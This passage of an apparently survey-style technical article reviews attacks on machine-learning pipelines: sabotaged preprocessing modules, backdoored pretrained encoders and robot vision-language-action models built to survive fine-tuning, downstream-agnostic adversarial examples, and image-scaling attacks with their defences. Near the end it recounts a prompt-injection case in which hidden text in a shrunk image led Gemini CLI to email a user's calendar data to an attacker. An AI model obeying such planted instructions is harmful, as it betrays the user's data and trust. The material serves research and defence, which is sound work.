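The module also worked on image categories that were not in its training data. Hu and colleagues trained a module for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 750 ImageNet categories and tested it on the other 250. Targeted success was 91.68%, and clean accuracy fell only from 58.96% to 58.48%. Liao and colleagues had likewise found that the protective denoiser helped a second classifier, a ResNet, and worked on 250 categories left out of its training. Networks of this kind evidently learn something general about how classifiers respond to images, which can be used for both attack and defence.

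### How robust the robust classifiers were

A budget of 0.004 is about an eighth of the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet budget of 0.01 is about two thirds of the usual 4/255. Small budgets suit an attack meant to show that imperceptible changes are enough, but they make the classifiers look more robust than they are. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps 86.17% accuracy without the module because the attacker may change each pixel value by only one grey level.

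Hu and colleagues trained this classifier by following Wong and colleagues, who showed that adversarial training with a fast one-step attack from a random starting point works about as well as the usual slow procedure. Wong and colleagues' best classifier trained this way had a clean accuracy of 83.81% and a robust accuracy of 46.06% at 8/255. *Auto-ART* gives the leaderboard's figure for their model as 43.21%. The ResNet-18 has a higher clean accuracy, 90.69%, which may mean that it was trained with a smaller perturbation budget. Hu and colleagues don't report its accuracy at 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28% at that budget, and nobody seems to have tried an amplifying module on a classifier that robust.

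An adversarially trained classifier would be a harder test, since the module would have to turn a change of one grey level into a change of more than eight, or into a kind of change that adversarial training had not covered. The module's loss permits any behaviour on perturbed images as long as the scores on clean ones do not change, so the module could in principle produce a clear picture of another object, as the steganogram decoder does. But the evidence so far concerns older convolutional networks.

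The transfer tests also don't show whether a module works in front of a robust classifier it wasn't trained against, which would matter to a saboteur who distributes one module to many customers. All three of the new classifiers had ordinary training, and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each had a module trained specifically against it. Hu and colleagues tested no defence that examines the module or retrains the classifier behind it.

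### Later sabotaged modules

No replication of the amplifying module seems to have appeared by October 2026, but several groups have since sabotaged other image-processing networks. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) first compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes classifiers fail when added to almost any picture. They then train a denoiser that cleans ordinary noisy images properly but adds this pattern whenever the input contains a particular trigger, a faint fixed pattern of its own. The attacker adds the same trigger to every image and needs no knowledge of the customer's classifier. This is much easier than computing new gradients for each image, but a defender who discovers the trigger can recognize it in every later attack. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) plants triggers in compression networks and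 also targets downstream vision tasks. *BadSR* (2025) plants them in super-resolution networks, which enlarge images and fill in detail.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026) trained super-resolution modules to enlarge images faithfully while making a classifier mistake war planes for tractor trailers. The attack doesn't require altering the input images. With five classes, up to 82% of the war planes got the wrong label, and accuracy on the other classes stayed at 97% or more. With twenty classes, targeted success was at most 26% and the enlarged images had visible flaws.

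The saboteur no longer needs anyone to alter the images after delivery, but this module is easier to notice than an amplifying one because F(G(x)) is now wrong on ordinary inputs. A customer who checks accuracy class by class would see most war planes misclassified in the five-class case, whereas the module by Hu and colleagues passes that test unless someone has altered the images.

The same difference also affects detection. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) looks for sabotaged super-resolution modules by examining their output. Its detector measures how much of each picture's energy lies at each level of fineness, from broad shapes to pixel-sized detail, and a trained classifier uses these measurements to judge whether the module was clean. When the training data included all three architectures under test,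 the detector was right 93.4% of the time. When the training data left out SRCNN, the simplest architecture, the detector classified every sabotaged SRCNN picture as clean. Sabotage adds energy at the finest level in the other two architectures' pictures but mostly reduces it in SRCNN's.

An amplifying module would probably be harder to detect this way. The sabotaged super-resolution modules leave traces in their everyday output, but the module by Hu and colleagues hardly changes clean images, so a detector might find nothing until an attack was under way.

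## Pretrained encoders reused by many systems

Hu and colleagues fitted their module to an existing classifier. A pretrained encoder is a module that is made first, and each user then builds a downstream system on top of it. The encoder turns an input into features, a list of numbers that other models can use. For example, a hospital might download an encoder trained on a million everyday photographs, add a small classifier (the head) and train the head on a few thousand pictures of skin.

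Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, counted 27,123 active machine learning projects on GitHub in 2016. Of these, 13.8% used at least one of seven popular pretrained components, so one bad component could reach many systems.

The encoder is the module G, the head is the downstream system F, and G(x) is now a list of features instead of a picture. The user can freeze the encoder and train only the head on their own data, or train both (full fine-tuning). Neither is likely to repair a weakness in G, because training corrects only the errors that show up in the training data, and that data doesn't include the attacker's inputs.

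The tilted classifier from the two-class proof is the extreme case. Its weights are w + ku, where u·x = 0 for every natural image x. Gradient descent changes these weights by adding multiples of the training images:

w + ku + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

The numbers c₁ to cₙ depend on the classifier's errors. None of the images has any component along u, so training on them leaves k unchanged, however long it lasts. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would slowly reduce k, however. The argument is only suggestive for a real encoder, because training a deep network on some inputs also changes its outputs on others, and the user's images may vary along directions in which the original data did not. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of a weakness survives.

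### Encoders altered to misplace one input

Zhang and colleagues studied an attack on a single input chosen in advance, such as a particular patient's photograph. The attacker changes some of the encoder's parameters, but not its architecture, and publishes the result, aiming to make every system built on it mislabel that input. The input itself stays unchanged, whereas in a contamination attack a small perturbation can spoil almost any input. The altered encoder is closer to a backdoor in the module that a single input triggers. Replacing the encoder with a sound copy and retraining the head would remove it.

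Their first target predicts diagnoses from hospital records. Its encoder assigns 100 numbers to each of 2,761 medical events, such as tests and prescriptions, and describes a patient by a weighted average over the events in the record. If x lists the weights and M holds the numbers for all events, then G(x) = Mx. The attacker adds a second matrix, E:

Ĝ(x) = Mx + Ex

A suitable E moves the chosen patient's features towards the wrong diagnosis but keeps Ex small for other patients. This resembles tilting, except that E responds to what is peculiar to one record rather than to a flat direction. The attack succeeded in over 75% of cases while changing the numbers for only 0.7% of the events, by at most 0.004. It altered fewer than 0.6% of the predictions for other patients.

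A deep network offers no such neat separation, because a single parameter can affect every input. For a skin cancer classifier, Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for parameters that mattered a lot for the chosen photograph and little for others. They then fine-tuned the whole system, as a user might. Success rose from 52% to 100% as the largest allowed change per parameter rose from 0.00025 to 0.004. About 3% of the other predictions changed, partly because training the same network twice never gives quite the same result. (The paper gives the share of altered parameters as 0.03% in one place and 3.3% in another, so it is unclear how few changes are enough.)

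A year later, much the same group described an attack that needs less information. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) assumed that the attacker has only the chosen input and one example of the target class, and knows neither the head nor the user's data. The alteration moves the chosen input's features towards those of the example, concentrating on features that change little when noise is added. The table shows the results for three systems after full fine-tuning on ordinary data.

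| System | Accuracy with the original encoder | Difference with the altered encoder | Chosen input gets the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 77.2% | 0.3% | 98% |
| Recognition of spoken digits | 82.2% | 0.6% | 96% |
| Face verification | 90.2% | 0.3% | 97% |

The skin dataset leaves about 650 images for testing, so an accuracy difference of 0.3% is about two images. No user could distinguish that from random variation between training runs. When Ji and colleagues altered one skin cancer encoder to target ten chosen inputs, the system still misclassified all ten in 90% of trials, and the accuracy difference grew to 1.2%.

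The fourth system steers a car using three cameras, each with its own encoder. When only the centre camera's encoder was altered, the other two did not compensate for it. The squared error in the steering angle was 0.22 on the chosen scenes, compared with an average of 0.018 for the unaltered system.

Ji and colleagues also put three other heads on the altered skin cancer encoders. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with an extra fully connected layer, 94% with a residual block, and 80% with a convolutional layer. Of the altered encoders, 73% worked with all three. The paper calls these encoders effective across "a variety of system architectures", but only the head varied and the encoder type stayed the same, so the 73% figure measures how little the attacker needs to know about F.

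### Why one input can move alone

Both papers attribute the attack's precision to the size and complexity of modern networks. A network with millions of parameters can memorize its entire training set, so it can also memorize one wrong answer. In a space with many dimensions, the boundary between two classes can bulge around a single point without reaching the points nearby.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the hospital records by varying how many numbers describe each medical event. As that count rose from 50 to 200, the attack succeeded more often and changed fewer predictions for other patients in all twelve combinations of disease and head. Against one diabetes predictor, success rose from 48.5% to 75.8%, while the share of other predictions that changed fell from 1.26% to 0.38%. Many of the other gains are small. The success rates move in steps of about three points, which suggests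 that each combination has around 33 patients and each step is one patient. Still, twelve results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance.

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of size by removing up to half the filters from a face encoder. The attack succeeded 28% more often on the full encoder than on the halved one. But the full encoder was also 13.3% more accurate, so the test cannot separate the effects of size and quality. It does suggest that a user who picks a smaller encoder for safety will lose accuracy.

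Size doesn't explain why the attack works with heads that the attacker has never seen. For that, suppose the head is linear:

F(v) = Av + b

Moving the features by Δ changes the scores by AΔ. Any head that separates harmless moles from cancers must raise the "harmless" score as the features move from those of a typical cancer towards those of a typical mole. The altered encoder moves the chosen photograph's features in roughly that direction. Ji and colleagues argue that most heads behave almost linearly because they often have only a layer or two. A more complicated head might resist the attack better, but it would need more training data than many users have. The 80% success rate with the convolutional head fits this explanation, though three heads are too few to confirm it.

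### Robot models that keep a planted behaviour

Vision-language-action models turn camera pictures and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Users download a general model and fine-tune it for their own robot and tasks. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in such models before release so that the robot would fail whenever a particular object, such as a blue mug, was in view. They point out that earlier researchers, who put backdoors in models that caption pictures or answer questions about them, assumed that nobody would retrain the model afterwards.

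The team first measured how much each part of a clean model changes during ordinary fine-tuning. The vision encoder, the language model and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's position and issue its movements. The team then planted the behaviour only in the stable parts. After a user fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on clean data, the attack scored 95.3%. It scored 42.2% when the team planted the behaviour throughout the model, and 10.8% when they planted it only in the changeable parts.

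The score is a composite. It multiplies two ratios and caps the result at 100%:

(1 − S₁/C₁) × (S₀/C₀)

Here S is how often the sabotaged model completes its task, and C is how often a clean model does. The subscript 1 means the trigger object is present, and 0 means it is absent. The score is high only if the robot works normally without the object and fails with it. But the score doesn't measure whether the robot made the movement the attacker planned, so "attack success" means only that the robot reliably fails. In the simulated tasks behind the 95.3%, the robot succeeded 95.0% of the time without the object and about 3% of the time with it.

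The results on a real robot arm were weaker, partly because even the clean model completed the three tasks only 29.3% of the time. The sabotaged model completed them 28.3% of the time without the mug and about 5% with it, for a score of 79.8%. The sabotage clearly still worked on real hardware, but a user with such an unreliable robot might blame the failures on the robot.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues also tried to remove the behaviour by resetting some of the model's modules. Resetting 20% of them lowered the score only from 95.3% to 90.4%, and normal task success from 95.0% to 93.2%. A partial reset can therefore miss the planted changes, but they might not survive a reset of the right modules. A defender who knows that stable parts are the best hiding place could reset those first. Degrading the camera pictures hardly helped either. Even severe JPEG compression left the score at 87.5%, as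 one might expect when the trigger is a whole mug rather than a faint pattern.

### Perturbations computed on an honest encoder

A public encoder can pass on a weakness even if nobody has tampered with it. Anyone can download it, compute its gradients and look for small perturbations that change its features. The resulting inputs are called downstream-agnostic adversarial examples, because the attacker doesn't need to see the head, the user's data or the list of classes.

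To see why this works, suppose that an attacker finds a perturbation δ that gives an image x the same features as some other image t:

G(x + δ) = G(t)

Then F(G(x + δ)) = F(G(t)) for every possible F. The head receives the same numbers in both cases, so no training of the head, adversarial or otherwise, can make it distinguish them. In practice the features match only approximately, and a head that reacts sharply to small differences might still separate them. Certificates make this precise by bounding how much F can increase the distance between two inputs. The steganogram decoder worked the same way, but it produced a picture of a truck, whereas the encoder produces a truck's features.

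An attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need a target image. Encoders place similar images close together and different ones far apart, and heads classify images by position, so moving an image's features far from their usual place is likely to change any head's answer. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied robots) used this idea in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) to compute a single pattern that an attacker can add to every image. They found that if the pattern pushes the features only just across a boundary, fine-tuning can shift that boundary and make the answer correct again.

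The attacks targeted encoders from fourteen training methods, most of which learn from unlabelled images, with a perturbation budget of 10/255, slightly above RobustBench's limit for CIFAR-10. Average success rates across eight combinations of attacker's and user's datasets ranged from 61% to 88% for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, and from 67% to 83% for those pretrained on ImageNet. Random guessing in a ten-class task is wrong 90% of the time, so the upper figures are close to chance performance. A visible patch covering 3% of the image succeeded over 90% of the time on average.

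The training method offered no dependable protection, so a user cannot choose the safest encoder by its training method alone. SupCon, which uses labels, produced the most vulnerable of the fourteen encoders when pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the least vulnerable when pretrained on ImageNet.

### Steering unseen heads to a chosen answer

By May 2026 attackers could also choose which answer the system gave. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker picks a "threat image" and trains a generator, a network that produces a separate perturbation for each picture. Training brings the altered picture's features closer to the threat image's, while a second loss term keeps the perturbation small. The attack succeeds if the user's system gives the altered picture the same label as the threat image.

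Giving each picture its own perturbation matters because pictures start at different places in feature space but must all be moved to the same place. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one shared pattern, average success fell from nearly 100% to 76% on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset. It fell to 35% on CIFAR-10 and to 9% on ANIMALS10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animal.

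The next table gives the average attack success rate over ten encoders, all pretrained on CIFAR-10 and frozen while the user trained a head. An attack with no effect would score about 10%, since roughly one picture in ten already belongs to the target class.

| Images the attacker used | User's task: CIFAR-10 | User's task: STL-10 | User's task: ANIMALS10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
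| STL-10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

The attack is weakest when the attacker prepares on CIFAR-10 and the user classifies animals, with success ranging from 21% to 98% depending on the encoder. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have nearly the same classes, so the high figures for that pair are weak evidence that the attack works on a task unlike the attacker's data. These results don't justify expecting 100% success on an unfamiliar task, but even 61% is far above the 10% baseline.

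"Targeted" also has a limited meaning here. Lei and colleagues count an attack as successful if the system gives the altered picture the same label as the threat image, even if that label is wrong. With a photograph of a sheep as the threat image, the attack scored 100% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, neither of which has a class for sheep. The attack made the encoder's output for every picture similar to its output for the sheep, so the head gave them all the same label as the sheep. An attacker who wants a particular label still has to guess which picture will produce it. This is easy if the user's classes are ordinary objects and harder if they are a company's internal categories.

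The attack also worked on CLIP, an encoder that learned from images paired with text. Across nine combinations of datasets, its success rate averaged 96% and was never below 68%. CLIP is more relevant to current systems than the small encoders in the main experiment. Lei and colleagues don't give a numerical perturbation budget for any of these tests, though their printed examples show that the balance between the two training terms affects how visible the changes are. Without a budget, we can't tell whether the 2026 attack needs a larger or smaller one than the 10/255 of the 2023 attack.

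Replacing the encoder does not always remove this weakness. Lei and colleagues trained generators on one encoder and used them against others of the same architecture, with success rates from 4% to over 99%. Where the rate is high, the two encoders share a weakness, as in an ordinary transfer attack. The same adversarial images may therefore still work after a user swaps one untampered encoder for another.

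### How much fine-tuning removes

Training only the head instead of everything can make a difference, but the difference is small in the available comparisons. The first row below covers sabotage, and the second covers honest encoders.

| Encoder | Only the head trained | Head and encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Altered speech encoder, from Ji and colleagues | 100% | 96% |
| Six honest encoders with STL-10 as the task, from Lei and colleagues | 99.9% | 97.2% |

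A frozen encoder passes on all its adversarial weaknesses, because the user receives exactly the G that the attacker studied or altered. Training a different head on it changes only F. Freezing the speech encoder also reduced accuracy by about 12%.

The outcome of full fine-tuning depends on how much it alters the affected parts of the encoder. Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning easily wiped out changes near the speech encoder's output. Changes near its input had to be large to have any effect, which hurt accuracy, so the middle layers were the best place to hide them. Location mattered even more in the robot models, where scores ranged from 10.8% to 95.3% depending on where the behaviour was planted. Fine-tuning therefore provides little assurance unless someone also knows which parts it altered.

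The weakness of an encoder that nobody has tampered with is not in one place that a defender could find. Fine-tuning makes the user's encoder differ from the public one on which the attacker computed the perturbation. Lei and colleagues explain the small drop in attack success by saying that a pretrained encoder is already close to its final state, so its parameters hardly move. They don't report how far the parameters moved. The exception was ReSSL, for which the attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 84.3% on average, and from 98.9% to 70.7% when the attacker had prepared on CIFAR-10.

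The average of 97.2% probably overstates the attack's success, because Lei and colleagues tested only six of their ten encoders after fine-tuning. The four they left out include the three that were hardest to attack on STL-10 when frozen. However, all these attackers worked from the public version of the encoder. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned version, or a good imitation of it, could compute new perturbations without losing any effectiveness.

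### What the encoder's user can do

A user can scan a downloaded encoder for planted behaviour, or try to damage the weakness without knowing where it is. Ji and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of their altered skin cancer encoder. At a noise level of 2.5% of the average parameter size, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time, and the system's accuracy dropped by 7.5%. Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested two defences for unaltered encoders, adding noise to the images and removing up to 70% of the parameters, and their attack withstood both.

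Adversarial training addresses the weakness more directly, but it can lower accuracy on clean inputs. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier method, Gen-AF, that raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. A user would also have to repeat the training for every new task.

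Their own defence, ZePAD, published in February 2026, replaces the single encoder with three. Two are public encoders from different training methods, which the user fine-tunes on adversarial examples. The training penalizes wrong labels. It also penalizes changes in the distances between different images' features, so that the encoders keep most of what they had learned. The third encoder learns only from the user's own clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and the final answer depends on each head's confidence. Networks tend to be more confident on inputs that resemble their training data, so the third encoder should dominate on clean images and the other two on attacked ones. A mismatch in confidence can also reveal that an image is adversarial.

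With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose by 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, fell by 0.12 points on STL-10, and rose by roughly 10 to 28 points on four other datasets. Those large gains probably come more from the third encoder, which learns the user's task directly, than from robustness. The title's claim of "zero sacrifice" holds only on average, since clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.83 points for one encoder.

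The gain in robustness is harder to judge, because the improvement of about 73% that the paper reports comes from the most favourable setting and is a poor guide to what a typical user would get. Every image has to pass through three encoders, which roughly triples the computation if they are the same size. The user also has to adversarially fine-tune two of them and train the third from scratch. A hospital with a few thousand pictures could probably manage this, but it would lose some of the convenience that made a ready-made encoder attractive.

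ZePAD's design makes sense against an attacker who knows only a public encoder, because the fine-tuned copies differ from the public version and the user never shares the third encoder. But Lei, Yang and Zhang built it for untargeted attacks. They also co-wrote the paper on the targeted attack that appeared three months later, which reports no test against ZePAD.

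## Image resizing that reveals a hidden picture

An attacker can prepare a picture that shows one thing at full size and another after an image resizer shrinks it. The model behind the resizer receives only the smaller picture. This works even though the resizer is an ordinary library function that programmers install in good faith and that shrinks pictures by a fixed formula. It has no learned parameters, unlike an encoder, which has millions that make its weaknesses hard to find.

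The resizer is the module G, and the model that receives the small picture is the downstream system F. Many image classifiers accept only one size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so the software around them must shrink most photographs first. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found the same need in self-driving software. NVIDIA's sample driving models took pictures of 200 × 66 pixels, and none of the cameras the company recommended produced that size. Sample programs for three popular machine learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, called the resizer automatically, so a programmer might not have known it was there.

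### A sheep that turns into a wolf

Xiao and colleagues start from a source picture S, such as a sheep, and a smaller target picture T, such as a wolf. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to the sheep that makes the resizer produce the wolf:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖G(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ

The tolerance τ is the largest error allowed in any pixel value of the wolf. Xiao and colleagues set it to 1% of the full range. Common resizers shrink a picture in one direction and then the other, and each step only computes weighted averages, so G(X) = LXR, where the matrices L and R contain fixed weights. The attacker can work through the two steps in reverse order and solve each row or column as a separate small problem with standard optimization software.

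Neither formula contains the classifier F, which receives a clear picture of a wolf. The same prepared picture therefore works against every model behind that resizer, including models not yet trained, and adversarial training of F doesn't help.

The attacker needs to know the resizing algorithm and the size of the small picture it produces. If the attacker gets either wrong, the resizer weights different pixels from the ones the attacker planned for, and the hidden picture generally doesn't appear. Cropping or filtering the image before it is resized also disrupts the attack, although an attacker who knows about that step can sometimes reverse it in advance.

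Keeping the image size and resizing algorithm secret offers little protection, because few combinations are in common use. Xiao and colleagues tested four commercial image recognition services by sending them pictures that would reveal a different animal under each combination. They searched 100 sizes and six algorithms with 150 pictures, which took a few minutes at most. Two of the services, Aliyun and Tencent, appeared to use the same size and algorithm, so the same attack picture could have worked on both.

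They then took 935 photographs without sheep and hid the same sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or a goat. Microsoft Azure's tags included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the pictures. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began to fix it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

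The same mismatch can deceive people who check training data. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), the attacker hides a backdoor's trigger in training pictures so that it appears only when they are shrunk. A person who checks the full-size pictures finds nothing wrong, but the network learns from the shrunken ones.

### Why a few pixels are enough

The simplest resizing method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel of the large picture for each pixel of the small one and ignores the rest. To shrink 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 256 × 256, it keeps every fourth pixel in every fourth row. It therefore uses only 65,536 of the 1,048,576 pixels, or 6.25%. An attacker who overwrites those pixels with the target image controls the entire output, while the other 93.75% still show the source image.

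Nearest-neighbour resizing works well enough on ordinary photographs because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so any one of the 16 pixels in a block can represent the rest. The difference between a pixel and its neighbours is therefore a nearly flat direction, meaning that it varies little in ordinary photographs, but the resizer responds fully to it. Like the steganogram decoder, the resizer can therefore swap in a target image, though nobody designed it to.

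Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a general rule from two numbers. The scaling ratio, β, is the length of the source picture's side divided by that of the small picture. The kernel width, σ, is the number of neighbouring source pixels along one axis that the method combines into one output pixel. The method places a window of width σ on the source, computes one output pixel, moves β pixels along and repeats. If σ is smaller than β, the windows leave gaps, and pixels in the gaps have no effect. The share of pixels that the method reads is at most

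r ≤ (σₕ σᵥ) / (βₕ βᵥ)

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. When both directions are alike, this is (σ/β)². Nearest neighbour has σ = 1, which gives the 1/16 above. Bilinear scaling, a weighted average, often has σ = 2, and then reads at most a quarter of the pixels at the same ratio. In an example that Quiring and colleagues print with β = 4, a hidden cat is invisible for σ = 1 and visible for σ = 2. For σ = 4 the attacker has to change every pixel, and the attack fails.

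A wider kernel of fixed size helps only up to a certain image size, and the attacker chooses how large a picture to upload. If the source is 4,096 pixels wide instead of 1,024, β rises to 16 and bilinear scaling reads at most 1.6% of the pixels. Most methods also give more weight to pixels near the centre of each window, so an attacker can concentrate on those even when the windows leave no gaps.

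Area scaling avoids both weaknesses. Its window grows with the ratio, so σ = β, and it gives every pixel in the window the same weight. Suppose every pixel in a block of 16 has a brightness of 200 and the attacker lowers one to 40. If nearest neighbour reads that pixel, it returns 40, while area scaling returns (15 × 200 + 40)/16 = 190. To make area scaling return 40, the attacker has to darken the pixels by an average of 160 levels, and anyone looking at the full-size picture would see a dark block.

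Whether a resizer magnifies a perturbation depends on the norm. Nearest neighbour copies pixels, so no output value can change by more than the largest change to an input value. A classifier that withstands ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on the small picture therefore still withstands them behind this resizer. The attack succeeds by breaking such a budget: it changes few pixels, but changes them a lot. (For the same reason, rounding to whole grey levels doesn't erase the hidden picture.)

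The root-mean-square change per pixel value can grow, however. If the attacker changes only the pixels that nearest neighbour reads, the small picture keeps the whole change but has only 1/β² as many pixels, so the root-mean-square change is β times as large, or four times in the example. Area scaling can't increase it, because the average of several changes is at most their root mean square.

### Vulnerable libraries and settings

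Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries. The table gives the kernel width of each method and, in brackets, the largest share of pixels the rule allows when each side shrinks to an eighth of its length.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 (1.6%) | 1 (1.6%) | 1 (1.6%) |
| Bilinear | 2 (6.3%) | 2 (6.3%) | 2β (100%) |
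| Bicubic | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) | 4β (100%) |
| Lanczos | 8 (100%) | not available | 6β (100%) |
| Area | β (100%) | β (100%) | β (100%) |

Caffe (using OpenCV), TensorFlow and PyTorch (using Pillow) all defaulted to bilinear scaling. The Caffe and TensorFlow implementations were vulnerable, while PyTorch's was much safer. But a programmer who called Pillow directly got nearest neighbour by default, the weakest method in the table. These findings apply to versions from 2019 and 2020, so the name of a library or method is not enough to tell whether a system in use today is safe.

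The windows over which Pillow averages pixels are wider than the distance between them, so they overlap. When Pillow shrinks a row of four pixels to two with bilinear scaling, the first output pixel is (3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃)/7 and the second is (x₂ + 3x₃ + 3x₄)/7. An attacker who changes x₃ to control the second output also disturbs the first, and has to compensate by changing other pixels.

The researchers hid pictures from ImageNet in 600 other pictures and gave the shrunken results to a standard classifier. The attack succeeded against the classifier with nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three libraries. Its lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. When 36 volunteers looked at the full-size pictures, they missed the hidden picture in most of those made for OpenCV and TensorFlow at scaling ratios above 5, but always noticed it in those made for Pillow's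 bilinear and bicubic methods.

Xiao and colleagues had reported success against every default method they tried. They counted an attack as successful if the result met their numerical constraints and fooled the application, but they didn't ask people to look for the hidden picture. Their figures therefore show that an attacker can control the output. The volunteers' answers are needed to tell when the attacker can also hide the picture from people.

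### Safer resizing and repaired pixels

Developers can defend a system by using a resizer that reads every pixel, or by first repairing the pixels that an unsafe resizer will read. Quiring and colleagues tested both defences against attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it.

To keep the hidden picture faint, the adapted attack on Pillow could change only two pixels freely in each small problem and the others by at most 10 levels. It never succeeded against bilinear scaling. It worked against bicubic scaling for one picture in 120, and that picture showed obvious traces of the target.

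Against area scaling, the attacker can either change every pixel in a block slightly or set a few of them to black or white. With both attacks, the classifier recognized the target every time, but the source image was largely overwritten. The black-or-white attack usually had to change around half the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. The attack that changes every pixel altered the pictures by roughly 95 grey levels (converted, like the next figures, from the paper's signal-to-noise ratio).

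The attacker did better when free to choose a source that already resembled the target. The average change then fell to about 40 levels, slightly below the limit of 45 that Quiring and colleagues had set for a successful attack. They still count these attempts as failures because the target was visible in every picture. Many of the attempts would have counted as successes under the numerical limit alone, so the case for area scaling depends partly on the researchers' own inspection.

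Area scaling also leaves some of the attacker's noise in the small picture. The classifier no longer labels the picture a wolf, but it doesn't always label it a sheep either, so an attacker who only wants a wrong answer may still get one. Equal weighting can blur details that are necessary for classification, and reading every pixel takes time, which matters in real-time systems.

The repair method identifies the pixels that the resizer will read and replaces each one with the median of the surrounding pixels, within a set window, that the resizer won't read. To control the median, an attacker has to change about half of those surrounding pixels. A faster version uses one of them, picked at random, instead of the median.

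Both versions stopped every standard attack. With the median filter, the classifier returned to its original answer on at least 99.6% of attacked pictures and kept its answer on at least 98.9% of untouched ones. The random version was less accurate, at about 88% to 98% on both attacked and untouched pictures. Attackers who knew about the median filter had to change around 40% of each window before the filter began to fail, and changing 20% already left clear traces.

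The paper describes the repair as a defence against all possible variants of the attack. That is plausible for attacks that swap in a complete picture, since the filter removes the pixels they depend on. But F still has its own adversarial weaknesses, and an attacker can look for a perturbation that exploits the filter, the resizer and the classifier together. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) uses this approach in two techniques for getting around the 2020 defences. Such an attack searches for adversarial examples of a particular classifier, so the attacker no longer has a single picture that works on every model.

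Some operators may prefer to detect and reject prepared pictures. Xiao and colleagues compared the brightness distribution of a picture before and after shrinking. The similarity was 0.96 for an untouched picture of a sheep and 0.50 for the one with the hidden wolf. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that newer methods reliably detect pictures that change completely when shrunk, even when the attacker knows about the detector. The methods also performed well when only a small part of the picture changed.

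### Hidden instructions in AI products

Many AI assistants now use vision-language models, which accept both text and pictures and can read words in the pictures. These models are less likely to require a fixed input size, but the products around them often shrink large uploads anyway. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that an attacker can hide written instructions in a picture so that they become legible only when it is shrunk. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has placed in the material it processes.

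The attack worked on Google's Gemini through its website, its programming interface and its command-line tool, Gemini CLI. It also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company. Trail of Bits first had to use test patterns to identify each product's resizing method, because libraries differ in how they implement methods with the same name.

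The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and Gemini CLI did not preview the version that the model would receive. The model followed the hidden instructions and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. It did not have to ask for approval because the Zapier connection approved every action automatically. Vertex AI Studio did show the user a picture, but at full size.

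According to the news aggregator AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but didn't consider it a vulnerability in the default configuration, since the user has to switch off safeguards first. Trail of Bits describes automatic approval as the default for the Zapier connection. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different products' defaults. The disagreement is about the data theft. Removing automatic approval would make the theft harder, but the model would still receive text that the user can't see.

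Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. If a product does transform a picture, it should show the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. The firm considers general protection against prompt injection even more important. In particular, text in a picture shouldn't be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it.

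It also advises against searching for the least vulnerable resizing method. This seems to conflict with the case for area scaling, but Quiring and colleagues tested hidden photographs, which require large changes over the whole picture. A few hidden words need only enough contrast for the model to read them, and a model may be able to read text that a person overlooks. Area scaling wouldn't magnify such faint text, but it might not remove it.

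Trail of Bits published Anamorpher, a tool that researchers can use to create and study such pictures. According to Thinkst's listing, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, extends the idea to audio conversion, dithering and other kinds of preprocessing.

### Newer attacks on vision-language models

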